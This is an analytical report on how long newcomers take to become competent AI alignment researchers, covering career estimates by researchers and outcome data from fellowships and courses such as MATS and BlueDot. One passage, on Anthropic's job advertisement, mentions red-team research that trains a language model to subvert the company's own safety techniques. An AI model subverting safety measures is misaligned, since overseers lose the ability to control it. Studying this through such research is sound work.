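# How long newcomers take to become competent alignment researchers, and where the time goes

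## What counts as competence and when the counting starts

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. It is a young part of the wider field of AI safety. In *AI safety technical research*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people worked on technical ways of reducing existential risk from AI in 2022. Many newcomers therefore come from other fields, such as software engineering, mathematics, physics or a doctorate in machine learning (the study of programs that learn from data). How long the move takes matters in practice to them and to whoever supports them financially in the meantime.

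The usual estimates run from a few months to several years. In a guide much of which dates from about 2023, 80,000 Hours says that exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields have sometimes made the move in under a year, while others may need several years to build up their skills. The estimates vary partly because people differ, and partly because those making the estimates start and stop counting at quite different events.

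### What alignment researchers do

Empirical researchers run experiments on existing AI models, mostly large language models of the kind behind chatbots. They train models, probe their internals and measure their behavior. MATS, a nonprofit that runs a large alignment research fellowship, calls this work the most common entry point into technical AI safety. The AI company Anthropic lists some typical projects in its job advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. An employee might train a language model to subvert the company's own safety techniques and see how well it succeeds, write scripts that generate test questions, or draft figures and text for a paper.

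Research engineers work on the same experiments, but they contribute mainly by building and running them. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) distinguishes research leads, who add value mainly by choosing good projects, from research contributors, who add it mainly by executing projects quickly. Most engineers are contributors. They need to program very well but need only moderate research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them.

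The line between researchers and engineers has blurred since 2022. Google DeepMind, hiring for its alignment team in 2026, thinks of everyone as a "member of technical staff", though some roles still depend more on engineering. It expects its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, and mostly cares how productive they are with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that he increasingly needed people to implement the obvious idea rather than work out the ideal one and write a paper about it.

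Conceptual, or theoretical, researchers rely mainly on reasoning and proof. One project at MATS is to work out under what conditions one learning process with limited reasoning power should come to trust another. No experiment on a current chatbot would settle that, and part of the job is to find a mathematical statement of the problem that makes it worth proving things about. MATS expects this work to take longer than experiments to produce results, and expects many of its theory fellows to keep refining their results after the program ends.

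How long a newcomer takes therefore depends on the kind of work. An experienced programmer who wants an engineering role may have already finished the slowest part. Rogers-Smith quotes Anthropic's view that long experience of writing code is the hard part, and that the company can teach the machine learning. Conceptual researchers get little empirical feedback, so Rogers-Smith puts great weight on judgment and a strong knowledge of the field for them.

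### The usual route in

The common route begins with an introductory course, such as BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, which is free, online and takes 30 hours. Participants read and write for two to three hours per unit, then discuss the material for two hours in a group of about eight. The course covers the main problems and techniques, and assumes only a basic grasp of how language models work.

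The next stage is technical training, either alone or at a bootcamp. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, ran its ninth bootcamp in London from October 5 to November 6, 2026. It lasted five weeks, or four for those who skipped the opening week on neural network fundamentals. Participants build and train a small language model, study reinforcement learning (training by reward), learn to write tests for models, and finish with a one-week project. They need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability before they arrive, so the five weeks don't include the time spent learning these.

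Most people first do alignment research under an experienced researcher during a fellowship. The next MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027; the one before it, in autumn 2026, lasted 10. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which accounts for roughly 60% of all the time people spend in the program. Someone who "did MATS" may therefore have spent three months in it or well over a year. Program lengths also change. Anthropic planned a six-month fellowship when it launched its own program in 2024, but the fellowship now offers four months of full-time research, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

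After a fellowship, people look for a job, start a doctorate or apply for a grant to continue on their own. A doctorate takes four to six years, according to 80,000 Hours, and the large majority of research leads have one. Grants have no standard length. Jay Bailey, whose route MATS describes on its site, joined the summer 2022 program, which ran for 5 weeks online and 8 in Berkeley, then won a grant for a project with a collaborator from the program. Bailey later evaluated advanced language models at the UK government's AI Security Institute and now works at Arcadia Impact.

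Plenty of people skip steps. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong software engineer could apply for some jobs immediately, and MATS accepts technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they show research potential. The standard programs (the BlueDot course in its fastest form, ARENA and the main MATS fellowship) would take about 18 weeks back to back. If someone reports taking two years, the rest of that time must have gone to study outside the programs, extensions, other work or waiting.

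### Where the clock starts and stops

The count could reasonably start at any of at least three points. One is a person's first serious reading about alignment, but this may be a few blog posts on a weekend, and few people could date it exactly. Another is the start of full-time study, when someone leaves a job or finishes a degree to work on alignment. A third is the first day of a program, which is the easiest to verify because the organizers have a record of it.

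All three measures leave out prior experience. A machine learning researcher with five years of doctoral training who takes a 30-hour course and starts an alignment job three months later looks quick by any of them. A physicist who has to learn to program along the way will look slower, even if both have spent the same number of years acquiring the skills the job requires. Comparisons between newcomers mean little without some account of what they had already learned.

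The choice of endpoint matters even more. According to the University of Chicago, over 80% of the fellows in one earlier cohort of Anthropic's program produced papers, so a first paper within months of starting a fellowship is a normal result. But a paper alone is weak evidence of competence, because a mentor has often proposed the question and helped rescue the project when it went wrong.

A first research job is better evidence, since an employer has staked money on the person, but the standard for getting one changes. Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience and some experience contributing to empirical AI research, so even its new hires are expected to have done research elsewhere. Getting a job also depends on there being an opening, so somebody can be good enough for one a year before being hired.

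Working without close supervision is closer to what most people mean by competence, but it is hard to observe. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show who is independent and who does well only with a mentor close by. Yet MATS expects fellows to pursue their research with high autonomy once they enter the extension, after about three months. A program can expect independence before anyone can verify it, so the date at which a fellow counts as competent depends on which of the two is used.

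The same interviews suggest that two of the endpoints may be getting closer together. Organizations short of senior staff told MATS that they have to hire people who need little supervision. If so, newcomers must now be nearly independent before they get their first job, and they get it later than they would in a field with enough senior staff to supervise apprentices.

The most demanding endpoint is setting an agenda, which means deciding what a line of research should be about and persuading others to work on it. Many competent researchers never do this and do not need to. For example, an engineer who makes other people's experiments run twice as fast counts as competent without setting an agenda.

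Another test of skill does not depend on anyone's hiring budget. Google DeepMind once said that it would probably want to interview engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, a remark that both Rogers-Smith and 80,000 Hours repeat. That figure is how long the task should take a qualified person, not how long that person took to become qualified. It also predates today's coding agents, which Google DeepMind now allows in all its engineering interviews. The company expects most candidates who decline to use them to fail.

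An invented example shows how much the choice of events matters. A newcomer starts reading about alignment in the evenings. After 6 months she leaves her job to study machine learning full-time for 3 months, then waits 4 months for a fellowship to begin. The fellowship lasts 3 months, and she publishes her first paper as it ends. She gets a research job 3 months later. Her manager stops supervising her closely 2 years after that, and within 5 years of her first reading she is setting her own agenda.

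| Clock starts at | First publication | First job | Work without close supervision | Setting an agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 16 months | 19 months | 43 months | 60 months |
| First full-time study | 10 months | 13 months | 37 months | 54 months |
| First program | 3 months | 6 months | 30 months | 47 months |

She can truthfully say that it took her six months, from the start of the fellowship to the job, or several years, from her first reading to the day she no longer needed close supervision. In a survey, her answer to "how long did it take you?" would depend on which period she had in mind.

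### Calendar time and working hours

Even with both events fixed, the duration can be given in calendar time or working hours. Calendar time is the number of months between the events. Working hours are the hours the person spent learning or doing research in those months.

Taking more weeks to finish the same course isn't evidence of slower learning, because the schedule may be part-time. BlueDot Impact teaches the same 30-hour course over six days at five hours a day or over six weeks at five hours a week. TARA, a bootcamp for people in the Asia-Pacific region, teaches ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks so that participants can keep their jobs or continue their degrees. ARENA itself takes about a third as many weeks.

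The unit also changes which activity seems to take the most time. The invented newcomer's first 16 months, up to the end of her fellowship, are an example. She reads for 10 hours a week, studies for 35 and works 40 in the fellowship.

| Stage | Months | Share of months | Hours | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 6 | 38% | 260 | 21% |
| Machine learning study | 3 | 19% | 455 | 37% |
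| Waiting | 4 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| Fellowship | 3 | 19% | 520 | 42% |
| Total | 16 | 100% | 1,235 | 100% |

(The monthly shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Reading took more of her months than anything else, but fewer of her hours than anything except waiting, which took none. If she had read for 40 hours a week, the same 260 hours would have taken a month and a half, and reading would have made up 13% of a shorter total, even though she would have learned no more per hour.

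Months and hours are useful for different purposes. Someone living on savings needs to know how many months the process takes. Someone writing a better textbook would want to know the hours, because a better textbook could reduce study time but not a four-month wait for a fellowship. A claim that newcomers spend "a third of their time" on reading is close to meaningless unless the person making it specifies whether that means a third of the months or a third of the hours.

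### People missing from the figures

Censoring tends to make the journey look shorter than it is. It occurs when some people have not reached the endpoint by the time of the survey, so their full durations are unknown. TARA tracked 15 of its 2025 graduates and found that 9 had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. The other 6 will take more than a year, if they get there at all, so averaging only the 9 known durations would leave out the slow cases. The median is less affected than the mean. Because more than half of the 15 succeeded within a year, the group's median is under a year however long the other 6 take, but those 6 could raise the mean considerably. Censoring is likely to be worse in a fast-growing field, where a large share of the people trying to get in have only just begun.

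Survivorship bias is the error of judging how long people usually take by counting only those who succeeded. If a researcher asks each member of an alignment team how long it took to get there, the answers will leave out the person who studied for two years, applied to four fellowships and went back to data science. A milder version affects figures from selective programs. MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, which is informative about people MATS admitted, but the figure excludes rejected applicants. 80,000 Hours' remark about people who needed less than a year has the same limitation, since it describes people who succeeded.

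Following the same group for longer reduces censoring, because more of its members reach the endpoint. It doesn't reduce survivorship bias if the group included only successful people to begin with. To avoid that bias, someone would have to list newcomers when they start and keep track of those who leave.

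## How long organization leaders say it takes

People who hire, fund and train alignment researchers have given estimates ranging from a few months to about five years. Most of these are passing remarks in career advice or in studies of hiring, and few have a stated starting point. The estimates also cover different kinds of researcher, who seem to develop at quite different speeds.

### Three types of researcher

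In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, organization leaders, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts about whom technical safety teams needed to hire. They had begun by looking into a common claim that the field was mainly short of research leaders. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) combines the answers into a "distilled consensus" without counting how many people held each view, so a reader can't tell whether an estimate came from twenty interviewees, one, or the MATS staff themselves.

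The staff sorted people into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to plan the next one. The staff's main example is Ethan Perez. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, come up with new ideas and agendas, and link theory to experiments. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research but contribute mainly by managing people and projects. The types are loose, and experienced researchers often fit more than one.

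An Iterator hired from outside the field can need "six months or more of upskilling", because the work demands deep specialized knowledge. Nearly all Iterators have already proved themselves elsewhere, often as productive engineers or academics, so six months is roughly what a good engineer needs, and a beginner would need much longer. Iterators can be useful while still learning, because a team with a long list of experiments can give some of them to an inexperienced Iterator. Iterators develop research taste as they do this work, though some never go on to lead a team.

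The MATS staff gave no figure for Connectors, only a "long lead time". A Connector has to absorb many different ways of thinking about the problem before producing anything of much value. Interviewees repeatedly said that Connectors need people to argue with regularly, in addition to study and experiments. The best people to argue with have little time and often work in places that newcomers can't easily enter. Even recognizing a promising Connector usually takes several experts some weeks of conversation.

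Amplifiers are the easiest to hire from outside the field. Organizations often take them on with little exposure to AI safety, since they can learn to manage people and projects in almost any industry.

In 2024 Connectors, who took the longest to develop, were also the hardest to place. Few organizations wanted another one, partly because most small organizations had formed around a founder who already had plenty of ideas. One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The objection is fair about demand, but it doesn't affect the claim that Connectors develop slowly.

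### Why a 10-week program picks people who are nearly ready

yams and colleagues also wrote that "in most cases, it takes years" to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully. The remark comes in their explanation of how MATS works, and they do not attribute it to the interviewees. The program's research phase lasted 10 weeks at the time, far too short to supply years of skill. MATS therefore looked for applicants who were "90 percent of the way there", which it found more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch.

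The 90% is a figure of speech, but taken literally it gives a rough estimate. If fellows covered the last tenth in 10 weeks, at the same pace as the rest, the whole process would take 100 weeks, or just under two years. If they learn faster in the program than before it, as MATS intends, the total would be longer.

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, described the same policy to Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety*. MATS picks the people it can turn into research leads and field-builders fastest, even if others would gain more from the program. Kidd thinks selection contributes more to the program's results than training does. One mentor, Neel Nanda, has applicants do a research task of about 10 hours before they get in.

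Kidd also sets a high standard for Iterators, whom he describes as people with strong research taste who work within an established approach. He gave his own doctoral work in quantum physics as an example. Someone like that has spent years learning to do research before starting to upskill in alignment. Not everyone meets the standard even after MATS. Haimes had met one or two alumni who were technically strong but weaker at forming hypotheses and testing them rigorously.

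### A higher bar for first jobs

MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 interviews. John Teichman, who conducted them, called the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. It contains no new estimate of how long newcomers take, but it helps explain why employers now expect so much of them.

Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so an organization with money to spare may still have too few supervisors to take on a junior. The people it can take on are usually experienced researchers who set their own agendas.

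These employers trust a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than they trust publications. A three-month fellowship often doesn't show whether a candidate can work independently, so some wanted to observe people for longer. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people, though less research would get done. Longer observation would add months to a newcomer's path into the field without requiring her to learn anything more.

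Some safety jobs at the leading AI companies are harder for newcomers to get. Staff who build safety methods into products must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. They need senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to learn, and the companies fill most of these jobs with existing employees.

The interviewees expected AI to raise the standard for newcomers again. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, but juniors often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations also expected Connectors, who take the longest to develop, to become more valuable within two years.

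The change may not be that simple. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs, and MATS has not formally checked how well its earlier findings held up. Demand for execution has not disappeared either, as Rohin Shah has a growing need for people to implement obvious ideas at Google DeepMind. AI also helps newcomers learn. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025) reports a striking improvement in Nanda's MATS fellows over six months and credits much of it to better language models. Newcomers may therefore reach a given level of skill sooner but still wait longer for a job, because employers ask for more.

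### Jobs outside technical research

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers 38 leaders of organizations that work on AI safety. Several of them said that, for roles other than technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship can give enough AI context to someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience.

The exclusion makes sense because an experienced operations manager may lack only an understanding of AI safety, much of which a course can teach. Researchers also need experience of choosing a research question, running the experiments and finding out why they failed, which they can't get from a course. The respondents' figure therefore fits Amplifiers much better than Iterators or Connectors. The respondents gave a similar figure for policy, where one to three years of general policy experience is enough to start having an impact.

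### Estimates by named researchers

Nanda's estimate is among the shortest. He writes about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and assumes his readers know basic Python and some machine learning. He advises them to spend at most a month of full-time work on the basics, then two to four weeks on small practice projects before trying more ambitious ones. In his part of MATS, newcomers to the subfield often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months.

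Those people have passed his application task and have an experienced mentor. They also work in a field that Nanda considers unusually easy to learn alone, because experiments need few resources and give quick results. He warns that most industry labs expect engineering skills that take much longer to gain.

Richard Ngo is similarly optimistic about getting started. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he says that people who can code can begin deep learning research with first-year undergraduate mathematics and learn the rest as they go. He doesn't say how long they will take to become good at it. For AI governance, he suggests that a beginner could write something that advances the frontier within six months.

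John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works mostly on theory, has given both a short estimate and a long one. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he recalls leaving his job as a data scientist in late 2018, trying several things, and receiving his first grant in late 2019. He guesses that someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted to do would need only "a few months". His background included a broad technical education, and he had already researched related problems and written about them online.

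A year later, in *Most people start with the same few bad ideas* (2022), Wentworth estimated that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to working on something plausibly useful. He guessed that about three-quarters of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI. They then have to discover for themselves why the idea falls short, and often why their next ideas do too. He said he was relying on "very limited data".

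Wentworth's two estimates are compatible because they measure the time to different events. A grant shows that a funder finds someone's plan credible, and he believed he was most of the way to maturity when he got his. He dates the notes containing his first bad idea to about 2016 or 2017, so even he had been working on alignment for two or three years by the time he got the grant. He had also spent about five years on related problems before turning to alignment, and he thinks this saved him only three or four years.

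Wentworth thought that training could shorten the process a great deal. In the summer of 2022 he trained about a dozen people at MATS, largely by having them look for flaws in their own plans and argue with each other. Judging by the quality of their project ideas, he tentatively estimated that the median participant gained about three years of progress. But MATS selects promising people, some of whom may have been well ahead of the typical newcomer when they arrived, and Wentworth was assessing his own teaching.

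Gleave, Ortega and McGowan say in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that it typically takes around five years to become a research lead who can develop an agenda and supervise others on it. They do not say when the five years begin, but they are probably counting from about the end of a first degree, because they recommend a doctorate as the default way to spend most of that time. They advise people who want to be strong research contributors to join a good team as engineers instead, where they will learn to execute projects faster.

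Older advice tended to specify a qualification rather than a number of years. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then at DeepMind, recommended a machine learning doctorate. In *FAQ*, Shah (2021) expected mainly research leads to have a doctorate or an extensive research record.

| Estimate | Source | Starting point | Endpoint |
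|---|---|---|---|
| A few months | Nanda | Admission to his part of MATS, new to the subfield | Paper at a top conference |
| A few months | Wentworth (2021) | Broad technical background and some related research | First grant |
| Six months or more | yams and colleagues | Proven technical ability outside the field | Ready to be hired as an Iterator |
| "Years" | yams and colleagues | Not stated | Meaningful contribution |
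| About 5 years | Gleave and colleagues | Probably the end of a first degree | Research lead |
| About 5 years | Wentworth (2022) | First idea for solving alignment | Plausibly useful work |

### How far to trust the estimates

All of these estimates are impressions. Wentworth gives dates for his own career, but nobody in the table gives start and end dates for a group of newcomers. Nanda says his fellows "often" publish within a few months, but he does not say how many failed to.

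Survivorship bias probably makes the leaders' estimates too short. Leaders rarely know how long the many applicants they reject had been studying, and they seldom learn whether those applicants succeeded later. A different mistake could make the estimates too long for older newcomers. In a comment on Akash's *7 traps that we think new alignment researchers often fall into*, one reader complained that many alignment experts seem to assume every newcomer is in their early twenties and has no expertise in anything else.

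Some of the people giving estimates have a stake in the answer. An employer saves money if newcomers learn at someone else's expense, so it has a reason to describe a high bar. MATS selects people who are nearly ready, and the claim that skills take years to develop helps justify that. 80,000 Hours published its survey in a newsletter meant to encourage job hunters. Personal history may also matter. Gleave did a doctorate and recommends one, while Nanda has none and thinks his career would have gone far worse if he had pursued one. They may all be right, but treating their agreement or disagreement as independent evidence would be unwise.

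Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different roles and endpoints. The short estimates are for people with strong backgrounds to reach a first paper, a grant or a contributor's job, while the five-year estimates are for people to learn to lead research or judge which problems matter. The same person could publish after four months and become a research lead after five years, which would be consistent with both Nanda's and Gleave's views.

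Wentworth disagrees with Ngo and Nanda more fundamentally, about what a newcomer should be doing. Ngo tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until it leads to code or theorems, and Nanda wants them running experiments within weeks. Wentworth expects people who concentrate on the technical details of one approach to mature more slowly, because they spend less time asking whether it is the right approach. A newcomer who followed Nanda's advice might have a conference paper within a year but have made little progress by Wentworth's standard.

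They also disagree about which ideas are bad. One commenter told Wentworth that the proposals he dismissed were reasonable research topics, though not yet solutions. Kidd also thinks AI systems that help with alignment research are worth pursuing. Someone working productively on such a system could count as a competent researcher at MATS but still be near the start of Wentworth's five years.

By the strictest standard, almost nobody has become a competent alignment researcher, so there are few cases to measure. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt, who spent about a decade on those problems, writes that most people in the field "don't do real alignment research". He thinks that no amount of reading can give them the understanding they need, and he does not estimate how long it would take to acquire.

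## What became of training program participants, and how soon

Training programs have lists of people who started on a known date, which most leaders lack when they guess how long newcomers take. A program can later count how many of those people have published or found work. Several have done so, but most recorded only what each person was doing on the day they checked. From such a record, we can tell only whether someone took more or less time to publish or find work than had passed since the program.

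### MATS alumni in 2024

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. The alumni had taken part roughly six months to a little over two years earlier. Seventy-two (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control (ways of keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during the program or since, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum with no peer review.

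More than half of the alumni did not reply, and their answers could have changed the results a great deal. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in all and about 85 who did not reply. Of the respondents, 56 (78%) were doing alignment work. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who did not reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. The same calculation gives a range of 31% to 85% for having published, and 22% to 76% for having an alignment job or internship.

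Neither extreme is likely. People who had left the field probably had less reason to answer the survey, which would put the true share below 78%. But because the survey was incomplete, MATS began looking up where each of its alumni worked in 2024. When it advertised its ninth program in 2025, MATS reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security. If that figure covers the people who ignored the survey, they can't have differed much from those who answered. The check is imperfect because "AI safety/security" is a wider category than alignment research, and the early alumni had had another year to find work.

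MATS also reported in 2025, when the program was about three and a half years old, that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups, including the research organization Apollo Research. This suggests that a minority of alumni reached or came close to the most demanding endpoint within a few years of the program, although founding an organization isn't the same as setting a research agenda.

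The only data on time that MATS reported from the 2024 survey were alumni's estimates of how much the program had sped up a publication: 10% thought by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These are estimates of time saved, so they don't show how long the publication took. They also depend on each person's guess about what would have happened if they had not attended. Asked about this, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and someone who would never have published can't estimate how many months the program saved. The 78% presumably leaves out people with no publication, since only 68% of alumni had published.

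Judging by respondents' descriptions of their work, the 78% may be a varied group. One respondent had just finished an introductory fellowship and was on a project at AI Safety Camp, another training program. Another was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research begun at MATS. A third had applied for safety jobs for years and was starting to doubt that it was worthwhile. None of the three had clearly finished becoming an alignment researcher, and the percentage of people "doing alignment work" doesn't measure how much longer they would need.

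MATS pooled the results of the four programs. Separate figures would have been more useful for judging how quickly participants progress, because readers could have compared people six months after finishing with people two years after.

### BlueDot Impact's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact admitted 342 people to an introductory alignment course in 2022. Its staff judged from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, the staff searched online for all 342, so that they wouldn't miss people who didn't reply to a survey. They checked LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and also used answers to an alumni survey sent in January 2024. They found 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety, or 36% of the group (BlueDot reports 37%). Of the 324 who weren't already working on AI safety when they applied, 105 had moved into the field, or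 32%.

About a third of the newcomers on the course got into AI safety within two years. The average time they took can't be calculated because BlueDot published no dates for individual moves. Even with those dates, the average for the 105 would be below two years however long the whole group takes, because the count leaves out anyone who moved later.

Two very different histories could produce the same count. In one, everyone in the group eventually moves into AI safety, with the same chance of doing so each month. If *r* is the yearly rate, the share who have moved after two years is 1 − e^(−2*r*). Setting this equal to 0.32 gives an *r* of about 0.2, so half the group will have moved after ln 2 / *r* years, or about three and a half. In the other history, the remaining 219 never move, and the typical successful newcomer among the 105 took less than two years. The truth is probably somewhere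 in between, and a second search in 2026 would have helped a lot to show where.

Some of the 219 who didn't move into AI safety work weren't trying to. Of the 105 who did, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, so applying to the course wasn't a reliable sign of intent. Others among the 219 may have taken a safety job and left it before January 2024, and the search would have missed them.

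"Working on AI safety" is also much easier to reach than competence in alignment research. BlueDot counted people doing roughly full-time work motivated by AI safety, which could include analyzing policy or organizing events, and did not assess the quality of their work. Organization leaders told 80,000 Hours that jobs like these can take much less preparation than research. A policy analyst who changed subject in three months would count the same as a physicist who spent two years learning to run machine learning experiments. The share who had become competent researchers within two years must therefore be smaller than 32%, but how much smaller is unknown.

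### Papers come sooner than jobs

The most complete record of time spent covers 36 MATS fellows who stayed for an extension after the winter 2023–24 program. They had about six months for research, with 10 weeks in the main program and almost four months in the extension, from April 1 to July 25, 2024. In its review of the extension, MATS reported that about 75% of these fellows published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS also reported that 57% had a conference paper accepted, but it describes this figure in one place as a share of those who published and in another as a share of the whole group, so the share of all 36 fellows is either 43% or 57%.

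Almost all of them said that in the first 10 weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. MATS followed up about five months after the extension, so a typical fellow in this group took between 10 weeks and about 11 months from the start of the program to publish something. These fellows had done well. MATS accepted 72% of the 50 who applied to stay on, based on their research plans and mentors' endorsements, and fellows generally had to win outside funding too.

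Finding a job took longer. Only 18 of the 36 answered the follow-up, about 11 months after they started the main program. Eleven of them were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no paid position. Depending on what the 18 who didn't answer were doing, between 31% and 81% of all 36 were working full-time on safety. Working full-time did not necessarily mean being employed. Six of the 18 who answered were doing independent research and four were pursuing doctorates. MATS says in one passage that 6% had joined technical safety organizations and in another that about 17% had found work at established organizations, so perhaps one to three people had jobs of that kind. Most fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do this and succeeded.

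A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, gives some idea of when alumni publish. It had 123 respondents, and an unsigned analysis breaks down the answers of 106 of them by the last program they attended. The table below combines each main program with its extension.

| Last program attended | Respondents | Had published |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 70% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 100% |
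| Summer 2024 | 23 | 74% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% |

About a third of the summer 2025 fellows had published, though they were still in the program or had just left the main part of it. Almost three-quarters of those who had started one program earlier, some six to nine months before the survey, had published. The share doesn't rise steadily after that. If time explains the difference, most MATS fellows who are going to publish do so within about nine months of starting, which fits the review of the 2024 extension.

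The table can't support much stronger conclusions than that, because its rows describe different people, some rows cover very few of them, and successful alumni are more likely to answer. The analysis is also inconsistent about employment. The share of respondents working at AI safety organizations is 50% to 80% or more in the summary but 83% to 100% in the table. The table also lists all four respondents from the 2024 extension as working at leading AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with MATS's own review of that extension. The job figures are best ignored, and similar errors may affect the publication figures.

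A program's publication rate can understate how many of its recent participants will eventually publish. In late 2025 Anthropic was still quoting its fellowship's early rate of over 80% of fellows producing papers. By the autumn of 2026 more than 200 fellows had taken part, and Anthropic said over 65% had published work. The program may have become less productive as it grew. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the first cohort had only 10 to 15 people, and they had two months longer than fellows get now. But the latest fellows have also had little time to finish and release their papers. If this is the main reason for the fall, the share for the same group will rise as those papers come out, even if no one becomes more capable.

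### What other programs record

Other programs have reported on their participants in 2026, some with more detail than others about how long outcomes took. LASR Labs runs a 13-week program in London in which teams of three or four write a paper under an experienced researcher. *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* (Kairos, 2026) gives results for several programs, including SPAR, a part-time research program that pairs newcomers with mentors for three months. BlueDot Impact now gives a rate for graduates of all its courses.

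| Organization | Outcome | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 6 of 26 had full-time safety jobs lined up | Last day of the course |
| Anthropic | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time | Not stated |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security | Not stated |
| Kairos | About 80 people in full-time roles | Not stated |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" | Within six months of finishing |

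ARENA measures its results too early to learn much about careers. All six participants with jobs lined up had received their offers before the course began, so the course had not led to any jobs by its last day, though two participants said they had entered hiring processes because of ARENA. In total, 19 of the 26 were in a hiring process, applying for jobs or planning to apply, and it is unknown how long they will take to find jobs. The two previous courses ended similarly, with 23 participants applying or planning to apply after the sixth and 24 after the seventh. After its summer 2023 program, MATS decided it was too early to judge the effect on careers and planned to check again 6 to 12 months after people had taken part. We would learn much more from ARENA's results if someone followed up with its participants in the same way.

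LASR Labs' 90% is the highest figure, but it is unclear how many alumni it covers or how soon they found work. LASR gave the same figure when recruiting for its summer 2026 program and for the one that starts in January 2027. The jobs it lists are not all in research, since some are at the EU AI Act office and at Coefficient Giving, a funder. Its publication record is more specific. Top machine learning conferences accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 program, but each paper was the work of a whole team and may have depended heavily on one or two members.

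Kairos counted roughly 80 former participants with full-time safety jobs. An AI agent searched for candidates, then staff checked each case and kept only people at organizations they considered committed to AI safety. Kairos calls the count conservative, but it doesn't say how many participants it started with. When SPAR recruited for its spring 2026 round, it listed publications and jobs among past participants' achievements but didn't say how common they were or how long they took.

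Kairos is unusual in estimating how long participants take to have an impact. When it started in 2024, it expected its best participants to need about one to three years. It now thinks the most promising need five to nine months. These might be the top 10% of participants in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, its program for organizers of university groups. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency. More people now drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety directly, when before they might have finished a degree first.

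If that is the explanation, the calendar time has shrunk largely because people put in more hours each month or skip stages they used to complete, and they may not be learning any faster. Kairos also doesn't define "impact" or say exactly when the count starts, and it picked out the fast people after seeing which participants looked promising. The estimate is a useful sign that the quickest entrants have sped up since 2024, but the other 90% of SPAR participants could be taking as long as ever.

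BlueDot's 25% has a clear time limit, which is rare. But it isn't directly comparable with the 32% of newcomers who moved into the field within two years of the 2022 course, so the two figures don't show that the journey has become much shorter. The 25% covers graduates, while the 32% covers everyone BlueDot admitted, including people who may have stopped attending. BlueDot also teaches AI governance and biosecurity now, and it doesn't explain what counts as an impactful role or whether graduates had their jobs before the course.

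### Why the average newcomer is missing

MATS admissions are selective, so its fellows are far from average. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 program, and about 120 received offers. According to the same unsigned analysis, MATS scored applicants for experimental research on research skills (50%), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). It also adjusted the research score for relevance, counting it at 60% if an applicant's experience was only distantly related to the mentors' topics.

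This is a sensible way to fill 120 places, but the outcome figures leave out the months or years that fellows spent earning those scores.

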